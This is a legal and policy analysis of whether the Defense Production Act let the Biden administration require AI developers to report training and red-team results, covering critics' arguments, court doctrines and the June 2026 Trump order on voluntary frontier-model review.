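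*Response to Bureau of Industry and Security Proposed Reporting Requirements* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, recommended that the requirements refer to NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use models. Referring to it might have shown companies more clearly which test results they had to report.

Few AI developers seem to have commented under their own names. Hugging Face (2024), which runs a platform for sharing AI models, did, but no filings by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft have been found. Large companies often leave commenting to their trade associations, and both SIIA and the Chamber drew on their members' experience when they disputed BIS's estimate of the workload. Developers who feared revealing secrets in their comments could still have filed, because BIS accepted confidential submissions if the sender also provided a public version.

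## Whether the government had the power to demand it

Companies that did not trust BIS to store their information safely could have refused to provide it and argued in court that the government had no right to demand it. None appears to have done so, but Republican officials and free-market analysts made that argument, saying that President Biden had used a law about military production to supervise a new technology.

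The disputed power comes from Section 705(a) of the Defense Production Act. According to the passages quoted in the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the president may obtain information and require reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the act. This includes information for "industry studies" of how well American companies can meet the country's defense needs. The section makes no exception for trade secrets. Congress evidently expected companies to hand over some confidential information, because it wrote protections for such information in Section 705(d).

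At the March 2024 hearing, Representative William Timmons asked whether executives could go to jail for refusing, and the witnesses could not tell him. Under Section 705(c), a person who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

### The supply of AI

In his written testimony for the hearing, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that the DPA deals with the specific risk that American industry might be unable to supply what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery. He saw no such risk in AI because the United States led the world and the order itself described AI capabilities as advancing at "rapid speed". He told the subcommittee that the White House seemed, if anything, to fear an oversupply. He also called the DPA an emergency law and objected that the order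 named no emergency and set no end date.

Section 705(a) does not require a shortage or an emergency, and the government can use an industry study to find out whether a shortage exists. The act also applies in peacetime. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, agrees with Chilson that Biden exceeded his powers, but quotes a provision about meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

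BIS argued that the armed forces needed more than a plentiful commercial supply of AI. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI in their products, and larger models might improve them further. According to BIS, the government therefore needed to know:

- how many companies were developing these models or had the hardware to do so, in case it needed to stimulate development
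- whether the models were reliable, since an unpredictable one in military equipment could injure or kill people
- whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate the models
- whether foreign adversaries or non-state groups could use them to develop weapons, in which case the defense industry might need to prepare countermeasures

Together, these reasons cover everything the order lists, from computing clusters to red-team results. They are less convincing as a description of what the military needed in 2024, because BIS's examples came from existing AI products and the rule would have applied almost entirely to models that had not yet been built.

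Biden's order had already made the connection with defense, though critics could have called this reasoning an afterthought because BIS published it more than ten months later. Chilson quoted the order's aim of ensuring "safe, reliable, and effective AI" in accordance with the DPA and called this a generic reference to the act. He left out the end of the clause, which mentions national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure.

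### Reporting and production

Chilson next objected that reports do not increase production. The DPA is best known for powers that serve that purpose. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', and Title III lets it pay for new factories and equipment. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript, Representative Tim Burchett asked what goods the order told companies to produce, and Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

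Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets officials collect the information they need to decide where to use their other powers, even if the collection itself, like a survey of shipyards, produces no goods. Chilson acknowledged this in his written testimony, where he identified Section 705 as the most relevant provision and wrote that the government most commonly used it for "industrial base assessments", which show where Title III money is needed.

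At the hearing, Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Thierer knew of no example, and Chilson knew only of the recent request under Biden's order. They may have been thinking of information collected for regulation, but BIS already relied on Section 705 for its regular surveys of defense-related industries. When Mace asked whether the government could now demand sensitive plans from firms in any emerging field, Thierer and Huddleston said yes, and Chilson said the order offered "no limiting principle". The government already had much of this power over fields that mattered to national defense.

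Chilson had a stronger argument about how long the reporting would last. He wrote that the DPA does not let a president micromanage industries on an "ongoing" basis. BIS replied, in effect, that AI required an "ongoing assessment" because policymakers needed up-to-date information. Section 705(a) allows the government to require reports and does not limit how often. Still, a study that continues indefinitely, with new questions every quarter, starts to look like supervision. A judge might have asked BIS when the study would end.

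### Congress's failure to act

Chilson's broadest argument was that the DPA cannot replace legislation. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Congress was considering dozens of AI bills (78 according to his written testimony, 28 according to the hearing transcript). He thought a president could not use a law from the Korean War to act before Congress did.

Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that when one branch fails to act, it leaves a vacuum that almost demands action from the others. By his count, the current Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them to name post offices. None of the AI bills had become law, and he did not expect any to. Turner Lee also said that Biden had used the DPA because Congress had not acted. "Congress just needs to act and legislate," she told Mace.

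These reasons for a president to act do not give him the legal power to do so. Timmons, a Republican, agreed that Congress had been slow but said this did not entitle the president to legislate. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. Mehra cites the case as a warning that courts will not simply accept a president's view of his own powers.

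Neither Connolly nor Turner Lee gave Chilson the better reply, that Congress had already legislated by passing Section 705. Turner Lee said instead that the DPA was there to give the country "some push" to keep up with China and others. This somewhat helped the critics' argument that Biden had used the act for general economic policy.

### The attorneys general's letter

The 20 Republican state attorneys general whom Mace cited, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo on 2 February 2024. Their letter was a response to the department's request for information about AI, not a lawsuit.

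The legal argument, as summarized by the Utah Attorney General, is that the DPA lets the president order the production of materials for military defense, but does not let him supervise the development of a technology through mandatory testing and reporting. The letter called such supervision a "gatekeeping function", which overstates Commerce's role under Section 4.2(a) because the department had no power to stop a training run or a release. The order also required companies to report test results but did not expressly require them to run any tests.

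Fox News quoted other passages, including a complaint that the order created a "governmental black box" because it did not disclose how the government would use the information. This criticism was fair in February 2024, because Section 4.2(a) listed what companies had to report but gave little detail about how officials would use it, and BIS did not publish its explanation for another seven months. The attorneys general also thought the process would favor large technology companies over newcomers, although only companies with enormous computing resources would have had to report.

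### Mehra's narrower objection

Mehra, a law student at Yale, made a more careful argument than the attorneys general. She accepted that Section 705(a) gives the president a lot of discretion, but pointed out that he may use it only for "the enforcement or administration" of the act. The information must therefore serve the act's purpose, which is to make sure the country has what it needs for national defense.

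The act defines national defense broadly. Congress added energy production to the definition in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. Mehra argued that even this definition did not cover Biden's concerns, such as fraud, bias, the labeling of AI-generated content and job losses.

Those concerns appear in the order's opening sections, which introduce more than 100 pages of instructions to dozens of agencies. Section 4.2(a), however, was about security and dangerous capabilities. Most of its subjects, such as biological weapons and attacks on software, are much easier to connect with national defense than job losses are.

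Mehra also relied on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court case about President Clinton's use of a government purchasing law. She read it as requiring a president to show a clear connection (a "nexus") between an order and the purpose of the law behind it. BIS tried to show one by describing what the military needed. Mehra would probably have found parts of that description too speculative, since she wanted the government to identify specific threats and tangible defense needs.

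However, she thought courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She suggested that he could also require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks, which would interfere with their work more than a report would. She objected to the breadth of Biden's order and the reasons he gave for it, but did not argue that the government could never demand sensitive information from an AI company.

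### *Loper Bright* and the missing lawsuit

For 40 years, under a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to decide for themselves what a law means. BIS proposed its AI rule less than three months later, so it could not have counted on a court to accept its view that red-team results belonged in an industry study.

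The decision would not necessarily have defeated the rule. The Court recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately gives officials discretion, and mentioned "appropriate" as a word that can do this. Section 705(a) uses that word and adds "in his discretion". A judge would still have had to decide the limits of that discretion, and therefore whether safety testing was closely enough related to national defense.

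Mehra also raised the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. The reporting itself would have been cheap for companies of this size. Even at $500 an hour, BIS's estimated 5,000 hours a year would have cost them $2.5 million in total, or $25 million if the estimate was ten times too low. Mehra expected further costs if compliance delayed new products. Political significance would have been easier to show than economic significance, because Congress and the states were debating so many AI bills.

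No court ruled on any of this. In January 2024, the free-market Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued the Commerce Department and NIST, but its *Complaint* (2024) asked only for records about how they were carrying out the order. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) objected that the order seemed to cover developers that had no contract with the government. The order did cover them, but Section 705(a) applies to "any person", not only contractors.

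The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) went further in its October 2024 comments on the proposed rule. It opposed the rule as an abuse of the Defense Production Act, called for its withdrawal and warned that it would place "sensitive proprietary information at risk". This comes closer to the trade-secret claim than anything in the trade associations' comments. However, the foundation is an advocacy group that would not have had to report anything itself, and its announcement does not identify a secret that a company would have lost.

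Nobody brought a direct challenge, probably for several reasons. Few companies exceeded the thresholds, and some of the leading developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and report publicly on the models' capabilities. They may not have wanted to fight the government over similar information. Courts also do not usually review a rule until it is final, and Trump revoked the order before BIS had finished its rule. A company could have challenged the January 2024 survey instead, but the major developers answered it.

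### Red-team reports and free speech

Some critics worried more about how officials would use the test results than about losing secrets. Steve DelBianco, the head of NetChoice, told Wired in October 2024 that requiring developers to report red-team results amounted to censorship. He expected officials to look for bias and disinformation, and developers to restrict their models' output to avoid trouble. At the hearing, Mace asked whether developers should have to hand over all their test data, "even those concerning politics or religion". The attorneys general called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for pressuring developers to make their models suit the administration.

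The proposed rule gave them some grounds for concern. Its definition of red-teaming listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws that testers look for. A company would have been red-teaming under this definition if it checked whether its model rated job applicants differently by race, and arguably if it checked whether its model repeated false claims about an election. BIS could have asked for the results of either test if it considered them "relevant".

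The order's interim list gives much less support. Biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-copying have little to do with political opinions. The remaining item, using software or tools to "influence real or virtual events", is vaguer. It seems to describe a model that acts through other programs, for example by moving money or operating machinery, but an official could have stretched it to cover a model that ran fake social media accounts. BIS's explanation of the rule mentioned neither bias nor disinformation.

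BIS could not have ordered a company to change its model's answers, but Thierer was concerned about informal pressure, which requires no legal authority. An official who had read a company's test results could have called the company to say that the administration was unhappy with them. The confidentiality rules that protected trade secrets would also have made such pressure harder for outsiders to notice.

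A company would have had a good legal argument for refusing to report results on political bias, because they have no obvious connection with the defense industry. Mehra's objection would have been much stronger against a question about political bias than against one about biological weapons.

### From the revocation to the June 2026 order

The proposed rule was meant to carry out Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS does not appear to have published a final version or a formal withdrawal. It could hardly finalize the rule as written, because the rule cites the revoked order as part of its legal authority.

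The revocation of Executive Order 14110 left in place Section 705 and the 2012 executive order that delegated the survey power to the Commerce Department. As long as Congress keeps Section 705 in force, a later administration could send AI developers another survey without reinstating Biden's order.

Trump signed his own order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models", a category based on a model's capability in cyber operations. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order requires appropriate protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, along with cybersecurity and nondisclosure terms. It states that it does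 not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Trump's order is voluntary, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". But a company that takes part may reveal more than it would have under Biden's order, which did not ask for access to the model itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that participants could face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". It also notes that a government collection of sensitive model details could attract attackers, much as Villasenor argued about the 2023 order.

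NetChoice supported Trump's general approach but worried about his successors. Patrick Hedger, its director of policy, feared that the framework "will not remain voluntary" unless Congress passed a national AI law or set further limits.

The government has also used compulsory powers since then. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit for public records, alleges that BIS sent Anthropic an export-control directive on 12 June that led the company to suspend worldwide access to two models within 90 minutes. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June. The Biden reporting rule would not have let BIS impose anything like these controls. The complaint also alleges that the White House finished the review framework by August but would not publish it or name the law behind it. If so, outsiders cannot check how well its terms protect companies' secrets.

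Other agencies can demand information from AI companies without the DPA. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can do so when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. Such an investigation usually concerns a possible violation of consumer protection law, whereas Section 4.2(a) applied to every developer above the threshold, whether or not anyone suspected it of wrongdoing.
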